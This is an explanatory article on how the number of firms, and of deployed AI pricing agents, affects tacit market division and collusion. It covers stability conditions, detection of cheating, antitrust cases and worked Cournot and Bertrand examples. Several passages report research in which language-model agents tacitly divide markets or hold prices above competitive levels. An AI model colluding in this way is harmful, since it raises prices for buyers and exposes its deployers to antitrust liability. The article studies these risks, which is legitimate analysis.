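# How the number of interacting AI agents affects the risk of tacit market division

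## What it means to divide a market without an agreement

In tacit market division, competing firms leave certain products, territories or customers to one another without ever agreeing to do so. It is a form of tacit collusion, in which firms that compete repeatedly keep prices or profits above the competitive level without communicating. Economists have asked since the 1930s how much this depends on the number of firms. The question now matters for AI agents too, because companies have begun to give them pricing and other repeated decisions, and someone must choose how many agents to run.

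### Two sellers and two products

In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) placed pairs of AI agents in a market with two sellers and two products, A and B. Seller 1 makes A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and seller 2's costs are the reverse. The price of each product is 100 minus half the number of its units on sale. The outcomes of this market are easy to work out by hand.

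If each seller maximizes only its current month's profit, given what the other does, each sells about 47 units of the product it makes cheaply and 27 of the other. Both products sell at 63.33. If seller 1 then stops offering B and seller 2 stops offering A, each becomes the only seller of one product. Each sells 60 units at 70 and earns about a quarter more than before.

| What happens in the month | Price of A | Price of B | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
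|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sell both products | 63.33 | 63.33 | 1,444 | 1,444 |
| Each sells only its cheaper product | 70 | 70 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Seller 2 goes back into A | 60 | 70 | 1,200 | 2,000 |

A seller that drops a product on its own loses 356 of profit. Its rival's withdrawal from the other product is worth 711 to it, so the exchange is profitable. The value buyers get above what they pay falls by 444 per product, which is more than the 356 per product that the sellers gain. Part of the sellers' gain is a real saving, because nobody produces at a cost of 50 any more. An outsider who sees each firm specialising in what it makes cheaply may therefore have trouble telling whether the firms are colluding or simply being efficient.

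The two sellers would be colluding explicitly if they had met and agreed on who would sell which product. The division is tacit if each merely noticed that the other had stopped selling one product and, in turn, stayed out of the market for the other product. Prices and the harm to buyers are the same in both cases.

Price fixing can earn sellers the same profit as market division. Suppose that both sellers can make both products at a cost of 50 per unit, and that each earns 1,111 when they compete. If each seller limits itself to 25 units of each product, both prices rise to 75 and each seller earns 1,250. They get the same prices and profits if each takes one product and sells 50 units of it. The first approach has the effect of price fixing, while the second is market division. Market division is easier to monitor because each seller need only check whether the rival has started selling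 the other's product.

### Why repetition matters

The last row of the table shows seller 2's incentive to break the division. If seller 2 puts 20 units of A back on the market, it earns an extra 200 that month and seller 1 loses 600. Seller 2 should do this if the two will never compete again.

If they meet every month, seller 1 can respond by going back into B. Both are then in the top row of the table, so seller 2 has gained 200 once and earns 356 less in every later month than it did under the division. Each seller stays out of the other's market as long as the other does the same, and neither has to announce this for it to work. How strongly it works depends on patience, which economists express as a discount factor, the weight from 0 to 1 that a firm gives to next period's profit relative to this period's.

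In theory, a known end date removes the reason to hold back. In the last month, sellers have no future profits to protect, so both take what they can. Knowing this, they have no reason to hold back in the month before, and the same reasoning extends back to the first month. Lin and colleagues therefore hid the number of rounds from their agents. When there is no known end, a standard result called the folk theorem applies, and sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any arrangement that pays each of them more than competition would. Plain competition also remains an equilibrium, however patient the players are. The theorem therefore shows that silent division can last, but not whether two given sellers will reach it.

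### Benchmarks and the collusion index

The example above is a case of Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities and total output sets the price. In Bertrand competition, firms choose prices and buyers respond. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a Bertrand market for its AI sellers, with products different enough that a seller charging slightly more keeps some of its customers. Each seller has a single product, so there is nothing to divide. This is true of much pricing research, so a good deal of the evidence about the number of agents concerns high prices and applies to market division only by analogy.

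Both kinds of market have the same two reference points. The Nash benchmark is the one-period outcome in which no firm gains by changing its own choice alone, as in the top row of the table. The joint-monopoly benchmark is the outcome that maximises the firms' combined profit. In the example with unequal costs, that is the divided market itself. The collusion index gives the position of an observed price or profit between the two:

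collusion index = (observed − Nash) / (joint monopoly − Nash)

An index of 0 means ordinary competition and 1 means full collusion. The index is useful when the number of firms changes, because the Nash benchmark changes too. For example, if sellers of one product each have a cost of 50, the joint-monopoly price is 75 however many sellers there are, but the Nash price is 66.67 with two sellers and 60 with four. If two sellers charge 70 and four sellers charge 66, the index is (70 − 66.67) / (75 − 66.67) = 0.4 with two and (66 − 60) / (75 − 60) = 0.4 with four, so all of the fall in price comes from ordinary competition. The number effect, meaning the change in *collusion* when the number of firms changes, is zero.

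Keppo and colleagues instead report the percentage by which prices exceed the Nash price. By that measure, the two sellers are at 5 percent and the four sellers are at 10 percent, so the larger group looks twice as collusive. Neither measure is wrong, but readers comparing studies need to know which one each study uses.

The index cannot detect division. In the equal-cost example it is 1 whether the sellers share both products or take one each. Lin and colleagues therefore add a measure of concentration, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares. For two sellers it runs from 0.5, when they share a product equally, to 1, when one of them sells all of it. But concentration does not show whether the price has risen. A lone seller of A that keeps output high, perhaps because the other might return, scores 1 on concentration while its price stays at the competitive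 level. Evidence of harmful division therefore has to show both that a rival is absent and that the price is raised.

### Where the question about numbers came from

In *The Theory of Monopolistic Competition* (1933), the American economist Edward Chamberlin contrasted small and large groups of sellers. When sellers are few, each can see that a price cut will take a noticeable amount of business from the others and that they will respond. A seller who foresees this will not cut, so the price settles at the monopoly level without any agreement. When there are many sellers, one seller's cut takes so little business from each rival that none has reason to react, so nothing restrains price cutting. Chamberlin did not specify how many sellers make a group large.

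The German game theorist Reinhard Selten modelled how the number of firms affects cartels in his 1973 paper "A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition, Where 4 Are Few and 6 Are Many." In the model, firms first decide whether to join a cartel, then the members bargain over output quotas, and then every firm produces. When a cartel restricts output, outsiders also benefit from the higher price, so firms are tempted to stay out, and more so as the number of firms grows. All the firms join when there are four or fewer, five is the borderline, and with six or more a cartel of the whole industry hardly ever forms.

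Selten's figures describe explicit collusion, although people often quote them as if they described tacit collusion. The firms in the model can make binding agreements on their quotas. Firms that can neither communicate nor make such agreements should find it harder to collude, and laboratory experiments with people have put the boundary lower, with two firms counting as few and four as many.

### The legal line

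Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US federal statute against cartels, covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies. A claim under it always requires an agreement, a rule the Third Circuit restated in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026). An agreement between competitors to fix prices or divide markets is illegal in itself, so courts don't need to weigh its effects.

The leading case on what counts as evidence of an agreement, *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, was about market division. Congress had opened local telephone markets to competition in 1996, but the regional companies mostly stayed out of one another's territories, and consumers sued. According to *Pleading an Antitrust Conspiracy in a Post-twombly World*, their complaint pointed to a remark by one company's chief executive that competing in a neighbour's territory might be "a good way to turn a quick dollar"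 but that this did not make it right. His remark describes the temptation in the last row of the table.

In May 2007 the Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that a complaint cannot survive a motion to dismiss with only "an allegation of parallel conduct and a bare assertion of conspiracy", as quoted in Mondaq's *Court Rejects Traditional "No Set of Facts" Formulation of Conley v. Gibson*. The complaint must place the parallel conduct in a context that suggests a prior agreement. The ruling concerns what plaintiffs must allege to get a case started, and the Court did not declare that staying out of a rival's territory is always lawful. But together with the requirement of an agreement, the ruling leaves truly tacit division largely outside Section 1.

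Litigation over pricing software has tested this distinction but has not changed it. The best-known case involves RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The federal government sued in 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the government alleged that landlords had agreed to share confidential data through RealPage and to use its software to align their pricing. Under the settlement, RealPage may not, with narrow exceptions, use competing landlords' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent. It may train its models on nonpublic data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases. A monitor will oversee the company for three years. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage did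 not have to admit wrongdoing, according to WSOC-TV.

The renters' class action also ended in settlements. Strupp (2026) reported the court's approval that autumn in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. Several states are still pursuing their claims. They reject RealPage's argument that the federal deal ends those claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Because the federal case and the class action both settled, neither produced a final ruling on whether the landlords had broken the law.

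Appeals courts have split over hotel-pricing software from another company, Cendyn. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit against Las Vegas casino-hotels in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision in April 2026. Three months later, the Third Circuit revived a similar suit against Atlantic City hotels. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* attributes the difference to the allegation that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data. A federal court has also blocked part of New York's law on algorithmic rent-setting, on constitutional grounds according to PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026).

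The Third Circuit's judges also wrote that having many competing firms can make a price agreement impractical, and that AI pricing software can overcome that obstacle by letting competitors coordinate and police one another without communicating. They offered this as background and supported it with a brief from an antitrust advocacy group, so it is a conjecture that still needs testing. All of these cases also involve one supplier acting as an intermediary between the competitors. Separate AI agents that only watch the market and do not contact each other have no such intermediary, so a plaintiff would face the same problem as the plaintiffs in *Twombly*.

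### Language-model agents and the choice of how many

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that makes repeated decisions from written instructions and a record of past rounds. Lin and colleagues gave each agent the quantities, prices, market shares and profits of the previous 15 rounds, along with its own notes, which it rewrote every round. They instructed the agents to maximise the firm's long-run profit. The agents did not know their rival's payoffs and could not message each other. Such agents are also used outside the laboratory. Keppo and colleagues cite a small shop in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude set prices, and Delta Air Lines, which announced that it uses generative AI for a portion of its domestic fares.

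Whoever deploys several AI agents chooses how many there are, often in a single line of a configuration file. This is true of agents that sell and of overseers, which are AI agents assigned to check the work or behaviour of other AI agents. In an ordinary market, by contrast, the number of firms depends on entry, exit and mergers, and a competition authority can at most block a merger.

The same person also sets the agents' incentives, through the instructions, and decides how alike they are, through the choice of model. Keppo and colleagues varied these three settings one at a time. They told some agents to care about a longer horizon than others, mixed models of different sizes, and raised the number of sellers from two to five. Companies that deploy agents seldom change only one setting at a time. A company that goes from two agents to four by adding two from another supplier has changed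 both the number of agents and how alike they are. If collusion then falls, the company cannot tell which change caused the fall.

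## Why each added firm makes silent collusion harder to sustain

In a model, adding a seller changes the incentives of all the others, even when costs, demand and patience stay the same. These factors are harder to hold constant in most deployments of AI agents.

### The stability condition

In the standard model, each seller keeps to the collusive price or quantity as long as all the others do, under the threat that if anyone cheats, they will all return to the Nash benchmark permanently. Economists call this a grim trigger strategy.

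Whether the threat works depends on three profits. C is what a seller earns per period while everyone colludes, D is what it earns in the period in which it cheats and the others do not, and N is what it earns at the Nash benchmark. With a discount factor of δ, the seller compares two streams of profit:

colluding for ever: C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ)

cheating now: D + δN + δ²N + … = D + δN / (1 − δ)

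Colluding pays at least as well if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN, and rearranging gives the stability condition:

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

The top of the fraction is the one-time gain from cheating. The bottom is that gain plus the profit lost in each later period, because D − N = (D − C) + (C − N). The Friedman index, named after the economist James Friedman, is the per-period gain from colluding divided by the one-time gain from cheating, or F = (C − N) / (D − C). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by D − C turns the threshold into 1 / (1 + F). In the two-product example above, with profits of 2,000, 1,800 and 1,444, the index is 1.78 and the threshold is 0.36.

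The index F is also the highest interest rate per period at which collusion is stable. A firm that can borrow and lend at a rate of R per period has a discount factor of 1 / (1 + R), so the condition becomes R ≤ F. For example, an index of 0.5 means that collusion is stable at interest rates up to 50 percent per period.

### Identical products and price competition

The simplest case is Bertrand competition between n sellers of the same product with the same unit cost. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission's competition department, use it as their base case. Competition drives the price down to cost, so N is zero. Colluding sellers split the monopoly profit M equally, so C is M/n. A cheater who undercuts the others by a cent takes every customer and earns almost all of M. The threshold is therefore (M − M/n) / M,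 or

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The minimum discount factor needed to sustain collusion is 0.50 for two sellers, 0.67 for three, 0.75 for four and 0.80 for five. An added seller weakens collusion because a cheater has more rivals to take customers from and a smaller share to lose afterwards. The change can be abrupt in this model. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that with a discount factor of 0.60, two sellers could keep the monopoly price, while three would have to sell at cost.

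### Quantity competition

Under Cournot competition the threshold rises much more slowly. In the earlier example, every seller makes the same product at a cost of 50 per unit, and the price is 100 minus half the number of units on sale. Colluding sellers together make 50 units and charge 75, so each of the n sellers earns C = 1,250/n. At the Nash benchmark each earns N = 5,000/(n + 1)². A cheater expects its rivals to stick to 50/n units each and chooses its most profitable quantity, earning D = 312.5(n + 1)²/n².

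Putting these into the Friedman index gives F = 4n / (n + 1)². The numbers for cost and demand cancel out, so the result holds for any market with a straight demand line and equal constant costs. The threshold is

δ ≥ (n + 1)² / ((n + 1)² + 4n)

| Sellers | Nash profit (N) | Collusive profit (C) | Cheating profit (D) | Friedman index | Cournot threshold | Bertrand threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
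| 2 | 556 | 625 | 703 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 313 | 417 | 556 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 200 | 313 | 488 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 139 | 250 | 450 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

(The profits and the index are for Cournot competition.)

Going from two sellers to five raises the Cournot threshold by 0.11 and the Bertrand threshold by 0.30. Ten Cournot sellers need a discount factor of 0.75, the same as four Bertrand sellers. A Cournot cheater cannot take the whole market, because its rivals' units are still on sale and every unit it adds lowers the price.

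In *Price-Setting Supergames with Capacity Constraints*, Brock and Scheinkman (1981) compared collusion on price with collusion on quantity and found that the two are equally easy to sustain at about 2.15 sellers. With two sellers, collusion on price is slightly easier to sustain, because the competition that follows cheating leaves no profit. With three or more, collusion on quantity is easier.

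They also found an exception to the rule that more sellers make collusion less stable. Suppose each seller has limited capacity, and together they can make barely more than a monopolist would choose to sell. A price war is then a weak threat, since the sellers earn close to monopoly profits even at full output. Another seller adds capacity, which makes a price war more damaging and can make collusion more stable. As more sellers enter, each one's share shrinks, which eventually outweighs this effect.

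The table also supports an objection to the usual view. Coleff and Rubbini (2025) argue that competitive profits fall faster than collusive profits as firms enter, so the relative reward for colluding can grow. In the Cournot example, colluding raises a seller's profit by 12.5 percent when there are two sellers and by 80 percent when there are five. The absolute gain also rises, from 69 to 111. But the gain from cheating rises faster, from 78 to 200, so the threshold still goes up. If sellers fail to collude because the gain is too small to justify the effort, a larger group may be more likely to collude.

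### No magic number

In both formulas, the number of sellers that can sustain collusion depends on how patient they are, so neither sets a fixed limit. Firms that change prices often discount the next period's profits very little. At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, a firm that sets prices monthly has a discount factor of about 0.996. By the Bertrand formula, 246 such firms could sustain the monopoly price.

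Collusion can persist below the threshold. At a discount factor of 0.5, none of the Cournot groups in the table can sustain the joint-monopoly price, but they can sustain a lower one. Repeating the calculation for lower target prices gives a highest stable collusion index of 0.94 with two sellers, 0.86 with three, 0.78 with four, 0.71 with five and 0.50 with ten. The boundary is sharp only in the unusually simple market where sellers compete on price with identical products. There, the same discount factor allows full collusion between two sellers and none among three or more.

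It seems unlikely that 246 firms could keep a monopoly price without talking. If they cannot, something other than the temptation to cheat must be stopping them. The two main possibilities are that firms struggle to notice cheating and that they struggle to settle on one outcome in the first place.

### Detecting a cheat

The stability condition assumes that rivals notice cheating immediately. If they take k periods to notice, the cheater earns D for k periods instead of one, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N). For four Cournot sellers, taking three periods to notice raises the required discount factor from 0.61 to 0.85.

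The American economist George Stigler argued that large groups fail to collude mainly because undercutting is hard to detect. In many markets a seller cannot see what its rivals charge, only that some of its customers have left, and customers also leave by chance. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a game of dice. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 and loses 20 could just be unlucky, but one who loses 400 out of 1,000 will conclude that the die is unfair.

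Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, calculated how much business a secret price-cutter can win before its rivals should suspect it. In his example, a market has 100 buyers, each with a 90 percent chance of returning to the same seller. With two sellers, the price-cutter can raise its sales by 4.2 percent without arousing suspicion. With ten sellers, it can gain 5.4 percent from each of its nine rivals, for a total of nearly 50 percent. The nine could limit this to 28.9 percent by comparing their figures. But comparing figures gets more expensive as the group grows, and one of the firms supplying them may also be cheating.

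Stigler's data gave his theory only modest support. Among 345 American radio stations, advertising rates were about 5 percent lower in counties with twice as many stations, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. He considered this weak relationship consistent with his view that the number and turnover of buyers matter as much as the number of rivals. Such figures also cannot distinguish the effects of collusion from those of ordinary competition.

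Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed how collusion can survive when firms have unreliable evidence of each other's output. The firms in their model choose quantities and see only the market price, which also moves with random changes in demand. They restrict output until the price falls below a set trigger, compete for a fixed number of periods, and then restrict output again. A firm that produces a little extra earns more now but makes a price war more likely. Collusion is stable when these two effects balance.

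Occasional price collapses don't prove that collusion has failed. In Green and Porter's model, no firm cheats, but price wars still break out whenever demand is low. Although the firms all know that weak demand is to blame, they must go through with the price war because otherwise each would have a reason to overproduce. In one illustration with weekly prices, a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks. The illustration uses values close to those Porter had estimated for American rail freight in the 1880s.

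Green and Porter did not work out the effect of adding firms, but the Cournot example suggests part of it. A colluding seller that makes one unit more than its share earns 24.50 on that unit, but the resulting fall in price costs it 0.50 on each of its other units. The net gain is 12 with two sellers and 19.50 with five. The extra unit lowers the price by the same amount in both cases, so cheating is no easier to detect in the larger group, but the group has to deter it despite the larger gain.

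Each added firm also makes it harder to tell who cheated. When demand is steady, a seller can subtract its own output from the total. With one rival, this gives the rival's exact output, but with two, it gives only their combined output. Sellers do not need to know who cheated if the punishment is a general return to competition, which hurts everyone. But they cannot punish the cheat alone, so every price war also hurts innocent sellers. This problem hardly arises when sellers have divided the market.

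If large groups struggle to collude because cheating is hard to detect, better information should let them collude. The Italian competition authority took this view in 2000, when it ruled against an information exchange among forty-four car insurers. Colombo and Grillo report in *Collusion when the Number of Firms is Large* that the authority argued the exchange relaxed the condition for stable collusion and so made up for the large number of firms. The insurers shared information directly, so this was not strictly silent collusion, but the argument still applies to any group whose members can easily see one another's actions, as software agents often can.

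More information does not always help firms collude, though. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, studied a pricing algorithm that observes demand or costs for all the firms and is designed to maximise their collusive profit. They found that this profit is highest when the algorithm withholds some of this information, which keeps prices rigid and sometimes pushes them above the monopoly level.

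### Settling on one outcome

Sellers who could sustain collusion must still reach it first. Each must guess which price or share of output the others have in mind, and trust them to stick to it. If each rival independently has a 90 percent chance of cooperating, the chance that all of them cooperate falls from 90 percent with one rival to 66 percent with four. Unequal sellers also have no obvious way to split the market.

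Ivaldi and colleagues call it intuitive that larger groups coordinate less easily, but note that there is little economic literature on the idea. The effect of group size is also easy to confuse with the effect of incentives. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2022) point out in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* that adding firms to a standard Cournot market both makes coordination harder and lowers the Friedman index, a measure of the incentive to collude. They therefore designed an experiment that varies the number of firms while holding the index fixed.

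The stability condition does not determine which outcome will occur, because many outcomes satisfy it. Four Cournot sellers with a discount factor of 0.9 can sustain any price from 60, the price when they compete, to 75, the joint-monopoly price. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) shows that, with punishments harsher than a return to the Nash benchmark, patient players can sustain even outcomes that are worse for some of them than competition, as long as each gets more than the least the others could force on it.

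A lower threshold need not mean more collusion in practice. Horstmann (2016), in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries*, compared the Friedman index with results from 23 sets of laboratory markets with two, three or four sellers. The correlation between the Friedman index and the collusion index for profits was only 0.005. It was 0.59 when he measured collusion relative to the outcome in which sellers treat the price as fixed, but that measure counts ordinary market power as collusion, and market power also declines as sellers are added.

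### When the assumptions fail

The formulas assume that all sellers are equally patient. When they are not, each seller's own discount factor must satisfy the condition, so in a group that shares profits equally, collusion can be sustained only if the least patient seller meets it. A larger group is more likely to include an impatient seller.

A larger market share can sometimes keep an impatient seller colluding. Ivaldi and colleagues show that, in the Bertrand case, a seller with a share s of the market needs a discount factor of at least 1 − s to keep colluding. Suppose three sellers have discount factors of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. Equal thirds fail because the third seller would need a discount factor of 0.67. A split of 25, 25 and 50 percent is stable, but the sellers would have to find it without talking. Keppo and colleagues' model of two sellers assumes one common collusive price, and in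 that model unequal patience and unequal access to data each make collusion harder.

Collusion can sometimes survive without the assumption that nobody knows when the market will end. A known last period rules out collusion if the one-period game has a single Nash equilibrium, as the linear Cournot market does. If it has several equilibria, players can reward earlier cooperation by choosing a better one at the end. Fudenberg and Maskin show that in a long game with a known end, a small chance that one player is not fully rational can restore the outcomes that an endless game allows. If the market might instead close after any period, the risk has the same effect as making the firms more impatient. A 10 percent chance of closing after each period lowers a discount factor of 0.99 to 0.89.

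Finally, sellers have to believe that the others will carry out the punishment. A return to the Nash benchmark is credible because no seller can gain by departing from it alone. Sellers may be able to punish more severely, for instance by pricing below the competitive level for a while. In one European case, shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with a particular rival's vessels. Such measures also cost the punishers money, so they need a reason to carry them out, such as the prospect of being punished themselves if they don't.

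Severe punishment would lower the Cournot thresholds but make the number of sellers matter more. If sellers could hold a cheater to zero profit forever, the threshold would be 0.11 for two sellers, 0.25 for three, 0.36 for four and 0.44 for five. This is a slightly steeper rise than under Bertrand competition, where ordinary competition already reduces profits to zero. The Cournot thresholds in the table rise more slowly because they are based on milder punishment.

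## How firms can settle who gets which market without talking

Sellers who keep a price high together have to guess the same price, while sellers who divide markets have to guess which seller takes which market. Each must then stay out of the others' markets even though entering would be profitable. Adding firms affects these two problems differently.

### Choosing an assignment

If there are n firms and n markets, the firms can take one market each in n! (n factorial) ways, which is 2 ways for two firms, 6 for three, 24 for four and 120 for five. If each firm picks a market at random, two firms choosing between two markets will pick different ones half the time, but five firms choosing among five markets will all pick different ones only about 4 percent of the time.

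If the markets are identical, any division that gives each firm its own market will do, so having many possible divisions need not make it harder to reach one. If firms pick markets at random, and a firm that is alone in its market stays there while the others pick again from the remaining markets, two firms need 2 rounds on average to divide two markets, and five firms need 3.5 to divide five. If all five firms picked again each round until every firm had its own market, they would need 26 rounds on average.

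This assumes every firm is already looking for a market of its own. Freitag, Roux and Thöni point out in *Communication and Market Sharing* that firms active in several markets can also collude by restricting output in all of them. More markets therefore give firms more ways to collude and to misunderstand one another. If some markets are worth more than others, the firms also disagree about which assignment is best.

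Cost differences can determine which firm takes which market. In the two-product example, each seller earns 1,800 if both keep the product they make cheaply. If they swapped products, each would earn 1,250, which is less than the 1,444 it earns by competing, so only the first assignment is worth having. With five firms, costs could single out one of the 120 possible assignments in the same way, provided each firm is the cheapest producer of a different product. Costs give little guidance if one firm is cheapest at everything.

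Firms can also use history to settle who gets which market. In 1990 the European Commission found that two chemical companies had kept to their traditional home markets for soda ash for at least 17 years, with Solvay supplying continental Western Europe and ICI the United Kingdom. *Collusive networks in market-sharing agreements under the presence of an antitrust authority* (Roldán, 2012) describes four savings banks in northern Spain that opened no branches in one another's traditional territories while expanding in other provinces. The banks had agreed to this explicitly. Minutes from 1990 record a commitment to "maintain the territorial status quo", and the Spanish authority fined the banks over €24 million in 2007. They apparently still needed to meet even though the assignment was obvious, but authorities are also more likely to catch firms that keep minutes.

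The order in which firms enter markets can lead to a division that nobody planned. Byford and Gans (2014), in *Collusion at the Extensive Margin*, imagine two chains that start in different parts of a country and expand until they are about to overlap. After competing head to head in a few areas, they realise how much wider competition would cost them and stop expanding. The few shared areas stay competitive, and each chain keeps its original territory.

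### A worked example

Suppose there are n identical firms and n identical markets, and the firms choose only quantities, as in Cournot competition. In each market, the price minus the unit cost is 90 − Q, where Q is the total number of units on sale. Cracau and Sadrieh (2014), in *The Divergent Effects of Long-Term and Short-Term Entry Investments*, used the same demand and cost in a laboratory game with home markets, but their firms chose prices as well as quantities.

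A firm alone in its market sells 45 units at a margin of 45 and earns 2,025. If a rival enters by surprise while those 45 units are on sale, its best choice is to add 22.5 units, which sell at a margin of 22.5 and earn it 506.25. Since all the firms will respond by competing everywhere, a firm that cheats at all should enter every other market at once. It gains 506.25 once in each of the other n − 1 markets, and from then on earns 8,100/(n + 1)² in each of the n markets.

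With two firms, the stability condition gives a required discount factor of 506.25 / (2,531.25 − 1,800), or 0.69. The last column of the table shows the discount factor the same firms would need if they shared every market equally.

| Firms and markets | Assignments | One-time gain from entering | Profit per period under competition | Discount factor needed to divide | Discount factor needed to share |
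|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 506 | 1,800 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 6 | 1,013 | 1,519 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 24 | 1,519 | 1,296 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 120 | 2,025 | 1,125 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 720 | 2,531 | 992 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

In this model, a firm always gains more by cheating on a market division than by cheating on an arrangement to share markets. A firm that cheats on sharing lowers the price of the units it was already selling, while a firm that enters a rival's market had no sales there to lose money on. Cheating on a division gains twice as much as cheating on sharing when there are two firms, but only 1.2 times as much when there are six.

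Division hardly becomes less stable as firms are added, as long as each new firm brings a market. Going from two firms to six raises the threshold for division by 0.02, compared with 0.14 for sharing, and three firms can divide slightly more easily than two. Each new firm adds a market that the others could enter, but it also increases what every firm loses per period if division gives way to competition, from 225 with two firms to 1,033 with six. With n firms, the threshold is (n + 1)² / (n² + 6n − 3) for division and (n + 1)² / (n² + 6n + 1) for sharing, so the gap between them shrinks towards zero in large groups.

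### When firms and markets do not match

Adding a firm makes market division far harder to sustain when no market is added with it. Suppose there are three firms and two markets, and two of the firms take one market each, leaving the third with nothing. If the third firm enters both markets, it makes 1,012.50 in the first period and the same in every later period of open competition. Since it has no profits to lose, the threat of open competition won't keep it out, however patient it is. The others could pay it to stay away, but that would take an agreement. They could also let it take turns in one of the markets, but then all three firms would have to guess the same rotation.

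A division is also harder to sustain when there is a market left over. If three firms divide four markets, one firm gets two and the others get one each. A firm with one market earns 2,025, exactly what it would earn by competing in all four, so it gains nothing from the division. Byford and Gans suggest leaving the spare market open to everyone. Each firm then earns the same there whether or not the division holds, so the threshold falls back to 0.67, the same as for three firms dividing three markets.

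An investigator who sees firms competing hard in a large market therefore cannot conclude that they compete everywhere. Byford and Gans suggest beer and soft drinks as possible examples. Producers compete for supermarket sales but sign exclusive deals with restaurant chains and sports venues, though such deals can also have innocent explanations. Byford and Gans propose testing whether a second seller could cover its costs in the smaller market. If it could, its absence is hard to explain by competition.

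### Noticing and answering a breach

When a firm enters a market that a division leaves to another firm, the breach is easy to see, and the victim usually knows who the intruder is. Freitag and colleagues note that the victim can then retaliate in the intruder's home market without disturbing its relations with other firms.

This more precise punishment is also milder. Two firms in the worked example would have to compete for at least three periods to cancel the intruder's gain of 506.25, even if they were perfectly patient. Byford and Gans also consider entry by mistake, such as by a manager who doesn't know about the arrangement. They find that a victim does better by entering a matching proportion of the intruder's markets than by entering all of them. The firms then keep more of their profit when mistakes happen, and the arrangement is at least as stable.

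An Australian case shows how threatened retaliation can drive a rival out of a market, and how it can expose the firms. The publisher Rural Press sold a newspaper in Mannum, and a newspaper based in Waikerie began selling there too. Rural Press wrote to the Waikerie paper's owners that it might have to expand into areas it had not traditionally served, and their paper promptly left Mannum. The courts found an anticompetitive agreement and fined both companies, with the letter as evidence. That evidence would not have existed if Rural Press had started selling in Waikerie instead of writing.

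How much an intruder gains also depends on whether the incumbent can respond before the intruder starts selling. Under Bertrand competition with n firms and identical products, a surprise intruder can undercut every rival and earn n − 1 extra monopoly profits. Division then requires a discount factor of at least 1 − 1/n, the same threshold as for sharing. Byford and Gans instead assume that a firm must visibly establish itself in a market before it can sell there. This gives the incumbent time to cut its price, so the intruder earns almost nothing, and the threshold for division is close to zero regardless of the number of firms.

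Under Cournot competition, early warning instead makes market division harder to sustain. An incumbent that sees a rival arrive cuts its output from 45 units to 30, so the rival earns 900 instead of 506.25. The threshold rises to 0.80 with two firms, 0.78 with three and 0.81 with six. Byford and Gans write that every added member makes division less stable, but here the threshold falls slightly between two firms and three. Division is easier to sustain when firms would compete harder after an entry.

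Fixed costs favour division as well. Belleflamme and Bloch (2008), in *Sustainable collusion on separate markets*, studied two Cournot firms that pay a fixed cost for each market they serve. Division becomes easier to sustain than sharing once this cost is large enough. In the worked example, the threshold is about 119 per market, or 6 percent of the monopoly profit. With five firms, it falls to about 36.

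### Contact in several markets

In 1955 the economist Corwin Edwards suggested that firms compete less when they meet in many markets, because an attack in one can bring retaliation in all of them. Economists call this mutual forbearance. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, were the first to analyze the idea formally and found that it holds only under certain conditions.

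Their irrelevance result applies to identical firms that meet in identical markets. If two sellers meet in ten markets instead of one, a firm that cheats has ten times as much to lose, but it can also cheat in all ten at once and gain ten times as much, so the required discount factor doesn't change. Yu and Luo (2025) report in *Coordination Effect of Oligopolists' Multimarket Contact* that linking markets also makes no difference when one firm has the same cost advantage in both.

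Multimarket contact helps firms collude when collusion is easier in some markets than in others. Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, illustrates this with two price-setting firms that have a discount factor of δ in one market and δ² in another. If the firms treat the markets separately, collusion requires a δ of at least 0.50 in the first and 0.71 in the second. If they treat the markets as one, 0.62 is enough for both. The threat of losing profits in the easier market is more than enough to deter cheating there, so the firms can use the excess to deter cheating in the harder one.

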